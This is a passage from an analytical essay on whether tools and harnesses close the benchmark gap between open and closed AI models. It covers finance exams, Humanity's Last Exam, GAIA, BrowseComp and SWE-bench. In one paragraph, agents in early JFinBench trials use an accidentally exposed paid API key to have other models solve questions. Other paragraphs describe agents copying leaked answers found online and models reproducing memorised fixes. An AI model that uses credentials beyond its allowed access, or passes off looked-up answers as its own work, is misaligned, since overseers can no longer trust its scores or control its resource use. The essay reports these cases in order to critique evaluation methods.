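Python narrowed the gap on two of the four image tests and widened it on the other two. On ZeroBench, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 23% without Python. With it, Kimi K3 scored 41% and Claude Fable 5 scored 46%. The test has only 100 main questions, so the new gap is five questions, but it shows that tools can help a closed model more than an open one. On the two tests where the gap narrowed, the change was about as small.

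### Twelve models on the same new exams

Vendors choose their own search engines and harnesses for these scores, so none of the gaps above was measured in a standard harness. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), from Sakana AI in Tokyo, provides a better-controlled comparison. It uses 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese finance exams, covering accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. Three closed and nine open models answered every question three times without tools. The models then answered them again with a terminal and web access, in Terminus 2, in mini-SWE-agent and, where the test software supported it, in the developer's own harness.

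| Setting | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Claude Fable 5, 95.8 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 83.4 | 12.4 |
| Terminus 2 | GPT-6 Astra, 97.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 92.1 | 5.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-6 Astra, 96.8 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 91.5 | 5.3 |
| Developer's own harness | GPT-6 Astra in Codex, 97.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro in Kimi Code, 92.9 | 4.1 |

This is close to the experiment needed to test the claim. A shared open harness with tools removed more than half of the gap between open and proprietary models, and about 5 points remained in both shared harnesses. Native harnesses gave the proprietary models no extra advantage. Claude Fable 5 scored 91.9% in Claude Code, its native harness, which was lower than its score without tools.

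Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since a model that starts at 95.8% can gain at most 4.2 points. Comparing error rates partly corrects for this. Without tools, the best open model's error rate was about four times that of the best closed model (16.6% against 4.2%). With each model in its best harness, it was 2.6 times as high (7.1% against 2.7%). The open models did narrow the gap, but by less than the percentage points suggest.

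The effect of tools also depends on the open model and the harness. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 84.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 11.9 points behind GPT-6 Astra in the same harness, so anyone who tested only that pair there would have concluded that tools hardly affect the gap. The older Kimi K2.6 fell from 59.1% without tools to 43.9% in Kimi Code.

### Where the gains come from

Code helps most when a problem has a finite number of cases to check. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 7 and have digits that add up to 10. A model without tools has to find an argument about remainders, or list the cases and risk missing one. A model with Python can write a loop that tests all 999 numbers without arithmetic slips and prints the answer, 10. Code is much less useful for a proof, or for a problem with infinitely many cases or too many to check.

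Longer reasoning can replace some tool use, as it did for gpt-oss-20b on AIME. Models that already calculate reliably also have little to gain from tools. In the finance exams, calculation errors were rare even without tools. Sugiura and colleagues analysed the commands of four agents and found that they used code for calculation in 9% to 28% of tasks.

Those agents searched the web much more often, in 56% to 66% of tasks. Missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure without tools, and search can supply it. For example, Claude Fable 5 without tools failed one accounting question in all three runs because its knowledge predated a March 2026 rule change. With web access, it opened the current law on the government's statute site and answered correctly every time.

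Open models had more of these gaps in their knowledge. Their scores without tools rose with their total number of parameters (a correlation of 0.82), as expected if larger models store more facts. Weaker models gained more from search because it gave them access to facts that the stronger ones already stored. The ranking still changed little, which suggests that a model needs some knowledge of the subject to decide what to look up and how to apply it.

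Models also differ in how well they use tools. Without tools, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4 all scored between 57.7% and 59.1%. In the Terminus 2 harness, GLM reached 87.6% and the other two about 70%. All three had the same tools and harness, so GLM must have used them better. The difference probably comes from training, since developers now train models specifically for long sequences of tool calls. Moonshot AI advertises 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls without human help in *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*.

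Some of the gain may come from having more turns and time, rather than from search or code. Five of the open models, including GLM 5.3 Flash and Mistral Large 4, sometimes reasoned until they hit the limit of about 131,000 tokens and gave no answer. The runs with tools spread the work over many turns and allowed six hours per attempt. This might help a model that runs out of tokens in one long answer, even if it never used search or code. The experiment didn't test this because it had no run with extra turns but no tools.

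### A seven-point lead that disappears

There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks the open Kimi K2.6 first, at 54.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 second, at 46.9%. On these figures, the open model leads by 7.1 points. The table's column for test conditions lists only "CoT" (chain of thought) for Kimi K2.6, meaning that the model reasoned before answering.

The open model's 54.0% is almost certainly a score with tools, because the later and stronger Kimi K3 scores only 43.5% without them. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with tools. When both models use tools, Claude Opus 4.7 therefore leads the open model by 0.7 points rather than trailing it by 7.1.

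The table has the same fault in third place, where Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at 44.4%. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Grok score among results with web access, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 51.4% with tools. Grok 4 Heavy also runs several agents in parallel and combines their work, so it gets more attempts at each question than an ordinary model.

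Comparing a score with tools to one without can also exaggerate a closed model's lead. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives only a score with tools, 57.2%. Kimi K3 scores 56.0% with tools, a difference of 1.2 points, but using its 43.5% score without tools would inflate the gap to 13.7 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 60.0%, above GPT-6 Astra but 5 points below the 65.0% that OpenAI lists for Claude Fable 5.1.

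Two scores labelled "with tools" may come from very different tests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview search, page fetching, code execution and up to 3 million tokens per question, while another entry at LLM Reference had a cap of 1 million. Claude Fable 5 scores 63.0% with tools in Moonshot's table, 63.8% in OpenAI's and 64.5% at AI Stats. That 1.5-point spread is half the 3-point gap between Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the smallest gaps on HLE depend partly on which table a reader uses.

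Some comparisons combine scores from different sources. *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models with New Techniques* puts the open model behind GPT-5 without tools (22.3% to 26.5%) and ahead with them (44.9% to 41.7%). Artificial Analysis measured the scores without tools, and Moonshot reported those with tools. Similarly, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) compares its own run of Deep Think with an HLE score for Gemini 3 Pro from Scale AI's leaderboard.

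The questions can also differ, because about 340 HLE questions need an image and some testers leave them out. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticises other leaderboards for mixing full-set and text-only results. Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only* seems to do this, since it lists the same 50.2% for Kimi K2.5 as Wizwand's full-set table.

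Moonshot's HLE score for Claude Fable 5 includes answers from a second model. Moonshot tested Fable 5 "with fallback", which means that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the questions Fable 5 refuses. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions.

### Answers that agents find online

Web search can also expose the answers, because HLE and many other tests are public. An agent looking for evidence may find the test question with its answer, much as coding agents can copy a finished fix from GitHub. The score then measures how well the agent can look up the answer. Epoch AI points out that testers have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites because the web is so large.

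Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss HLE. A second model reads every transcript and flags answers that seem to come from such a source, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases wrong. When a better detector found three more cases for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered its score from 53.1% to 53.0%. DeepSeek doesn't state in its model card what its agent could search, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it took similar precautions for its 60.0% score.

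Wang and colleagues tried to measure the effect on six sets of medical questions. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba whose searches and page visits are fully visible. They looked for three kinds of leak. The mildest was a search result whose address pointed to a known dataset or exam site. The next was a page that repeated much of the question without its answer, which they detected by measuring the longest stretch of shared text. The most serious was a page that gave away the answer, which they detected by using another language model as a judge. When checked against human labels on one dataset, the judge found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

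The agent found a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian medical entrance exams. In the newer sets, it did so for about 1% of questions in MedXpertQA and 2% of a sample of 149 HLE questions. The agent usually adopted the answers it found. On MedMCQA, its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after.

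The evidence for the headline result, that leaks inflate scores by up to 4 points, is much weaker. That figure matches the difference between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 HLE questions and its 20.8% on those where no suspicious address appeared. But the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The same subtraction on MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, would imply that leaks lower scores by about 3 points. The two groups of questions evidently differ in difficulty, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of leaks.

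The MedMCQA data allow a rough estimate of how much leaked answers raised the agent's score. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and 84% of those where it saw only a suspicious address. If it would have scored 84% on the leaked questions without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its total. Search added 15 points overall, so most of that gain would remain. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly by rerunning the agent with the leaking sites blocked.

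Frequent leaks don't always raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Restricting the search engine doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu, an agent that seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a leak rate of 78% on questions written from PubMed articles.

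An agent with a shell may also get help from other models. In early trials for JFinBench, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left a key for a paid model service in the agents' working environment, along with a question whose image was missing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the key to have two closed Gemini models read figures. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 59 calls to other models and asked one of them to solve the problem. The researchers excluded these trials. If they hadn't noticed, part of an open model's score "with tools" would have come from a closed model.

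The final JFinBench runs had very little leakage, because the exams were only months old and the researchers checked every attempt. In 8 of the 11,556 Terminus 2 attempts, a search result had given the agent the answer, and the researchers scored all 8 as zero. All 8 came from open models, but they are far too few to explain a gap that shrank by 7 points.

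## The open copy of OpenAI's Deep Research

Research tasks depend on tools far more than exam questions do, because the agent first has to find the web pages and files that contain the answer. On 2 February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a closed research agent that browses for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. Two days later Hugging Face published an open harness intended to reproduce it.

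Both teams tested their agents on GAIA, a set of 466 questions at three levels of difficulty, each with a short answer that a program can check. One hard question asks which fruits in a 2008 painting were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later served as a film prop. The agent has to recognise the fruits, work out which ship the film used, find the menu and list the matches in clockwise order, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong.

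OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports 67.36% with one attempt per question, and 72.57% when the agent combined 64 attempts. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports 55.15% after a little more than a day's work. Microsoft's Magentic-One, from which Hugging Face borrowed a text-only browser and a file reader, held the earlier record for an open harness, at about 46%. Closed or mixed systems had already scored higher, since OpenAI lists a previous best of 63.64%.

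### A closed model in the open harness

Hugging Face's announcement describes the open copy's 55% result as "powered by o1", OpenAI's closed reasoning model of the time. AlternativeTo's *Hugging Face releases open source rival to challenge OpenAI's Deep Research agent* adds that o1 reportedly outperformed open models such as DeepSeek R1. The harness could also run open models, but Hugging Face left that test for later. The result therefore shows how quickly outsiders could rebuild the software around a strong closed model, but not how well an entirely open system would have done.

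Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) later ran the missing test. Its page *HF Open Deep Research* lists results for 15 combinations of model and effort setting in Hugging Face's harness, and two of the models are open. *GAIA Benchmark* adds results from HAL's own general-purpose harness. Both sets of results are for the 165 public validation questions.

| Model | Type | Hugging Face's harness | HAL's harness | Change |
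|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | Closed | 62.8 | Not listed | |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 57.6 | 30.3 | −27.3 |
| o4-mini, high effort | Closed | 55.8 | 54.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 50.3 | 49.7 | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | Closed | 35.8 | 64.2 | +28.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 28.5 | 36.4 | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 24.8 | 30.3 | +5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 19.4 | 32.7 | +13.3 |

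The best open model in Hugging Face's harness scored 34 points below the best closed one, GPT-5. GPT-5 is several months newer than either DeepSeek model, so GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison for DeepSeek V3, and GPT-4.1 still led by 22 points. An open system built in early 2025 from this harness and DeepSeek V3 would have trailed Deep Research by about 39 points, while the o1 version trailed it by 12.

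These scores are rough. HAL ran each combination once, and the open models' gains in the second harness were only 13 and 9 extra questions. The closed models' scores changed much more, in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.9% in Hugging Face's harness, far below the older Claude Opus 4. That low score looks more like a poor fit between model and harness than a lack of ability. The DeepSeek models may also have been a poor fit, but they scored low in both harnesses and in neither came within 25 points of the best closed model.

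### Actions written as code

Hugging Face credited most of its improvement over the earlier open record to letting the model act by writing short Python programs. In most harnesses, the model requests each action in JSON, a text format for labelled data.

Suppose a model has a list of 20 towns and must find the combined population of those with more than 10,000 inhabitants. With JSON requests, it fetches 20 pages, receives them all in its input, and then picks out and sums the relevant numbers. With code, it can write a loop that fetches the pages, extracts the populations, sums those above 10,000 and prints the total. The pages stay in the program's memory, so they don't take up the model's limited input, and the model can reuse them several steps later.

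When Hugging Face switched the same setup to JSON, its score fell from 55% to 33%. That 22-point drop from changing the harness is almost twice the gap between the copy and OpenAI's product. However, the result comes from one model on one test, and the post gives no margin of error.

Later experiments found smaller and less even gains. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 closed models 309 problems that test whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven models did as well or better with code. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, but GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. GPT-4o and two other older models tended to write `\n` where a line break belonged, which crashed their scripts. The functions didn't do anything, so the scores measure only whether the models made the right calls, not whether they could have finished a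 task with the results.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, ran three open models on 119 tasks in simulated office software with 42 tools and checked whether each task had been completed. Using code raised the completion rate from 85.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36.1% to 55.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano. Gemma 4 gained 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Two of these gains depended on a note Rai had added to each tool describing the data it returns, such as whether the result is a list or a dictionary. Without the notes, Nemotron solved only 16.0% of the tasks with code and Gemma 66.4%, well below their scores with JSON. Qwen's score hardly changed. An evaluator who left out the notes would have concluded that code actions harm Nemotron and Gemma.

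Open models can therefore gain a lot from writing actions as code. Whether they gain more than closed models is unclear, because Patel and colleagues tested only closed models, Rai tested only open ones, and they used different tasks.

### Training to use the tools

The copy and the original differed in more than their harnesses. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, a newer model than o1, and OpenAI had trained it specifically for web research. Hugging Face, whose own browser could read only text, also suspected that OpenAI had a better one.

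OpenAI says in the Deep Research system card that it used reinforcement learning to teach the model to search, click, scroll, interpret files and run Python. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times with real tools, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Some of OpenAI's tasks had known answers. For open-ended tasks, another reasoning model graded the result against a list of criteria.

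A harness can give any model a search tool, but it can't change the parameters that determine how the model uses that tool. The model still has to decide what to search for after a query fails, when to abandon a page and when it has enough evidence to answer. The harness can include general advice on these choices, but reinforcement learning lets the model practice them on thousands of pages where that advice may not fit.

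OpenAI's own project went through a stage much like the open copy. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, the team first built a demo by prompting existing models, and trained a model for browsing only after winning internal support. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the team argues that optimising directly for the outcome works much better than trying to "glue together models" not trained for the task.

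That is plausible, but the team gave no figures to support it and had a product to promote. OpenAI's announcement has no score for the same model before its browsing training, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 12 points come from the newer model, the browser or the training. The announcement's other main result, 26.6% for Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam against 9.4% for DeepSeek R1, is even less informative on this point because only Deep Research had a browser and Python.

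The true difference on GAIA may also be larger than 12 points. OpenAI found that the answers had leaked widely online, so it blocked several sites. Hugging Face's post mentions no such precaution.

### Open models trained as research agents

Anyone with the weights of an open model can train it further, so open developers could copy OpenAI's training method as well as its software. By September 2025, *SFR-DeepResearch* had described a recipe for generating search tasks harder than those in public datasets and training an agent on them with reinforcement learning. The agent also learns to manage its notes. When they grow too long, the harness warns the agent, which must choose what to keep.

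Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, the open agent that Wang and colleagues used to study leaked answers, was also built this way. *CORE* (2026) reports that it has 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active for each token, and describes two stages of training on synthetic research tasks.

On the GAIA questions that need only text, agents like these caught up with closed models from 2025. Wizwand's *Deep Research on GAIA Text-Only*, a table from April 2026, lists the open REDSearcher-30B at 80.1%, GPT-5 at 76.4% and Tongyi DeepResearch at 70.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose open model, scored 75.1%. The text-only questions differ from HAL's set, and the table combines results from different harnesses, so these numbers support only the broad conclusion that open models had improved far beyond the 25% to 36% that DeepSeek V3 and R1 scored.

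Reinforcement learning didn't always raise scores. The small DR-Venus-4B model scored 65.4% after training on examples of good research runs, and its reinforcement-learning version scored 64.4%.

The top scores on the full GAIA leaderboard are now a poor way to compare models. In Steel.dev's copy, the leading entries score 87% to 89%, and most of them combine several models. Lenovo's Lemon Agent, for example, used GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

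The gap is clearer on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of facts that are hard to find but easy to check. The scores below come from *SearchArt* (2026), *Glasseek* (2026) and Wizwand.

| Model | Type | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 84.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 74.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 67.8 |
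| Glasseeker-9B | Open, trained for search | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 52.0 |

Specialised training helped Glasseeker-9B score almost 10 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B, which has three times as many parameters. Glasseeker-9B also beat Gemini 3 Pro, although its developers ran it in their own harness and the Gemini score appears to come from elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer Google's best model by then, and its successor scored 24 points higher than Glasseeker-9B. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are better matched because both date from early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model, scored 9 points higher.

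Closed models also lead on newer tests that grade longer pieces of research. On the 203 everyday and professional tasks of *LifeSearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol met 63.4% of the weighted requirements, Claude Opus 5 met 56.1%, and GLM-5.3, from the open GLM family, met 49.2%. GLM-5.3 generated about as much text per task as Claude Opus 5, so a difference in the amount of work doesn't explain its lower score. On *DRBench Pro* (2026), the three leading systems were Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, all closed. Deep Research outscored most newer agents, although it is more than a year older than the other two leaders.

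### Five closed models in three harnesses

None of these scores isolates the effect of the harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tried to do so by running five models in the same three harnesses on the 139 validation questions of Levels 1 and 2. He published his hypotheses before collecting the data, gave each model three attempts per question in each harness, and completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. All five models were closed, so the study can't show whether open models gain more from a better harness than closed ones do.

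In the simplest harness, ReAct, one model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model plans the work, carries it out and reviews the result, taking a separate role for each. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then starts afresh to execute it.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses. A software fault involving fetched web pages stopped many Claude runs, so Starace calculated the differences twice, once counting those runs as wrong and once excluding them.

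| Model | Level 1, without faulty runs | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 2, without faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest effect is 28 points, on Level 2, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role harness. The difference halves if the faulty runs count as wrong. Excluding them is reasonable because the model didn't cause the faults, but it may have removed some harder questions that required more browsing.

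Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where the strongest model gained the most. That counts against the assumption that a better harness mainly helps weaker models catch up. The tools argument relies on this assumption to conclude that open models will gain more than closed ones.

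The choice of shared harness can change which model scores higher. On Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.7 by 69% to 56% in ReAct, but Claude led by 84% to 75% in the three-role harness. But Gemini leads in both harnesses if the faulty runs are counted as wrong.

Part of the 28 points may come from the tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Claude Opus 4.7 improved by similar amounts in both, which could come from either the tools or planning. The comparison is cleaner for Gemini, which scored 86% in the plan-first harness and 75% in the three-role one with identical tools. That 11-point difference came only from how the work was organised.

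The search tool also used the model provider's own search service where one existed. Starace's harness code is open, but Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 could each use a proprietary search service. An open model in the same harness would need a different search engine, so a lower score might be partly due to the search results rather than the model alone.

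## SWE-bench Verified: three models in three harnesses

Starace's grid on GAIA contained no open models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran a similar grid on coding tasks with one closed model and two open ones. They concluded that the harness often affects an agent's score more than the model does. This gives little support to the tools argument, because most of the effect they measured was common to all three models and so did not change the gap between them.

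### The benchmark and its faults

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 GitHub issues used to produce the disputed gpt-oss scores. Two groups of hidden tests check each repair. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group passed before the repair and must still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

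In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half the benchmark's issues come from one project, the web framework Django. About 90% of the benchmark's issues would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour to fix. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so models have probably seen the code in training, and often the fix as well.

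OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. Some tests require details that the issue never mentions. One test imports the function `get_annotation`, so a working repair that names it differently fails. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fix for certain tasks from memory.

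About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. If no model could solve them, scores could not exceed about 84%. Yet Vals AI measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, so the model failed only 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82. Memorized fixes probably explain some of those passes, though a model can also guess a likely function name, and the benchmark's maintainers may have repaired some tests since the audit.

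Memorised fixes distort comparisons between models, because developers train their models on different data. Memorisation matters less when one model runs in two harnesses, since the model has memorised the same fixes in both runs.

### Harness swings on public leaderboards

In a newsletter post on benchmarking, Epoch AI reported that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. When Vals AI ran both models in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 led by 8.8 points, which is smaller than either model's maximum change from switching harnesses.

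Epoch AI found that weaker models depend more on the harness. Brand and Denain give the open DeepSeek R1 as an extreme case. It scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools at the time and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report, which used a harness called Agentless. A custom harness raised the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by less, from 62.3% to 70.2%. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often couldn't call the tools at all, and then failed the task regardless of their ability to fix the bug.

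The largest differences between harnesses come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the Princeton project that also ran GAIA. It compared SWE-agent, a harness built for repairing repositories, with its own generalist harness. The scores are on the leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random subset of 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini at high effort scored 50% and 2%. The scores of the open DeepSeek V3 differed by only 14 points, but its higher score was just 24%, which left less room to drop.

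Differences in ability are unlikely to explain such drops. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in one of the harnesses and 0% in the other, where its run still cost $586. When a run costs that much and fixes nothing, the more likely cause is a fault in the harness or a misunderstanding of its instructions. The scores are also rough, since each task is worth 2 percentage points and most model-harness combinations ran only once. Claude Opus 4.1 ran twice in SWE-agent and scored 54% and 68%.

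A 34-point difference is too large to be chance, but it shows how much a model loses in a harness not designed for coding. SWE-agent beat the generalist harness in 11 of 12 comparisons. Differences between harnesses designed for coding are smaller. In a table compiled by Guo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 72.7% in Anthropic's own harness, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's harness.

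### The experiment

None of these comparisons varied only the harness. Zhang and colleagues tried to do so with the closed GPT-5.4 and the open Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They picked these models because their scores on the LLM Stats coding leaderboard were within a point of each other, at 44.6, 45.4 and 45.3. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, kept the full set's mix of difficulty, and ran every combination of model and harness twice. They limited each run to 50 steps and each response to 4,096 tokens.

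The minimal harness adds each step to the model's input in order and never shortens the history. It describes every tool at length, passes on raw error messages and doesn't retry a failed tool call. It accepts an empty patch as an answer.

The improved harness summarises older steps and searches them for the five most relevant to the current step. It offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, rewrites errors in a structured form, and tries a call up to three times if it times out or the network fails.

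The full harness adds a short self-check after every step, a detector for repeated actions, and an option to return to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose an agent edits a function and then mistypes the test command, so no tests run. In the improved harness, the model may mistake the lack of failures for success and submit the patch. The full harness flags the empty test run, so the model can try again before submitting. Judging by the logs, most of the full harness's extra gain came from checks like this one, which also caught patches that fixed the reported bug but broke something else.

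| | Type | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4's lead over the best open model | | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | |

The closed model, GPT-5.4, leads in the minimal harness and falls behind as the harness improves, as the tools argument predicts, but only GLM-5.1 beats it in the full harness. GPT-5.4 leads Kimi K2.6 by 3.0 points in both the minimal and full harnesses, so an experiment with only those two models would have found the same gap in both.

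The grid is more convincing as evidence that comparing models in different harnesses can mislead. GPT-5.4 in the full harness beats GLM-5.1 in the minimal harness by 11.0 points, but GLM-5.1 wins by 10.5 points when the harnesses are swapped. A leaderboard that listed only model names could therefore rank either one higher.

### What the ratio of 7.8 measures

Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid with two variances. In the notation used earlier, where *S(M, H)* is the score of model *M* in harness *H*, they are

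$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[S(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[S(M,H)].$$

Harness variance (HV) measures how far one model's scores spread across the three harnesses. GPT-5.4's scores are 4.0 below, 0.5 below and 4.5 above their average of 59.0, so its HV, the mean of the squared distances, is 12.2. HV averages 18.5 over the three models. Model variance (MV) measures how far the three models' scores spread within one harness, and it averages 2.4. Average HV is 7.8 times average MV.

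The typical spread is 4.3 points across harnesses and 1.5 points across models, a ratio of 2.8. Squaring the spreads makes the contrast look larger than it is in points.

From this result and the public leaderboards, Zhang and colleagues argue for the Binding Constraint Thesis. It holds that on long tasks, with frontier models of comparable ability, performance often varies as much between harnesses as between models, or more. Their explanation comes from control theory. At each call, a model's only information about the task is what the harness puts in its input. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't correct one if the harness leaves out the evidence. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it because Zhang and colleagues did not measure the quantities in their theory, such as how many steps pass before a correction reaches the model.

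The gain that all models share when the harness improves accounts for 88% of the variance in the grid. It is visible in the average scores for the three harnesses, which are 53.2, 58.0 and 63.2. Consistent differences between models account for 3%, and the remaining 9% is the interaction, meaning that a change of harness helps some models more than others. Only the interaction could have changed the gap between open and closed models, so the ratio is the wrong statistic for studying that gap.

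### Chance and the six reversals

Zhang and colleagues cite changes in rank as evidence that the interaction between model and harness matters. They compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and find that the order of the two models flips in six of the nine comparisons. For example, GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 in the minimal and improved harnesses but loses in the full one, which counts as two reversals.

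Six reversals is the maximum. Two models can finish in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must agree on each pair, and each of the three pairs can contribute at most two reversals. If every harness ranked the three models at random, all six reversals would appear 47% of the time. In the first of the two runs, ties between models reduced the number of reversals to three.

The 100 tasks are too few to settle such small differences. If a model would solve 60% of a very large set of similar tasks, its score on a sample of 100 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points, and would fall within about 10 points of 60% in 95% of samples.

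Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because a hard task lowers both scores. The error then depends on how many tasks one model solves and the other doesn't, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) offers a rough guide. It ran GPT-5.5 on all 500 tasks in two plain harnesses, and the outcomes differed on 12.4% of them. Outcomes would probably differ more often between two different models. Even at 12.4%, the standard error of a lead on 100 tasks is 3.5 points, and the 95% margin is about ±7 points. GPT-5.4's leads of 2.5, −0.5 and −2.0 points are all well within that margin. At that rate, confirming a lead of 2.5 points would take about 760 tasks, more than the benchmark's 500.

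No score in the grid changed by more than one point between the two runs, which is unusually steady. *SWE-Touch* (2026) found a standard deviation of 2.0 points for both GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 over three runs on SWE-bench Verified. The rankings repeated in the second run, but both runs used the same 100 tasks, and another 100 might rank the models differently.

The same estimate casts doubt on the ratio of 7.8. If the three models were equally good, chance alone would produce a model variance of roughly 2 to 4, depending on how much averaging two runs reduces the error. The measured variance is 2.4, so the ratio may be a real harness effect divided by noise. The evidence for the harness effect is stronger, because GLM-5.1's 13-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance and all three models improved at both steps.

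### The choice of models and harnesses

Zhang and colleagues selected models that already had similar scores, so the variance between models was likely to be small. They limit their thesis to comparable models and acknowledge that the leaderboard they used to find these models also depends on harnesses. But if the models in an experiment hardly differ, almost any change of harness will look more important than the choice of model.

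Scores in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) show how much this selection matters. Qwen's researchers ran two closed and five open models in three common harnesses. OpenHands, like SWE-agent, is an open harness for software work.

| Model | Type | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
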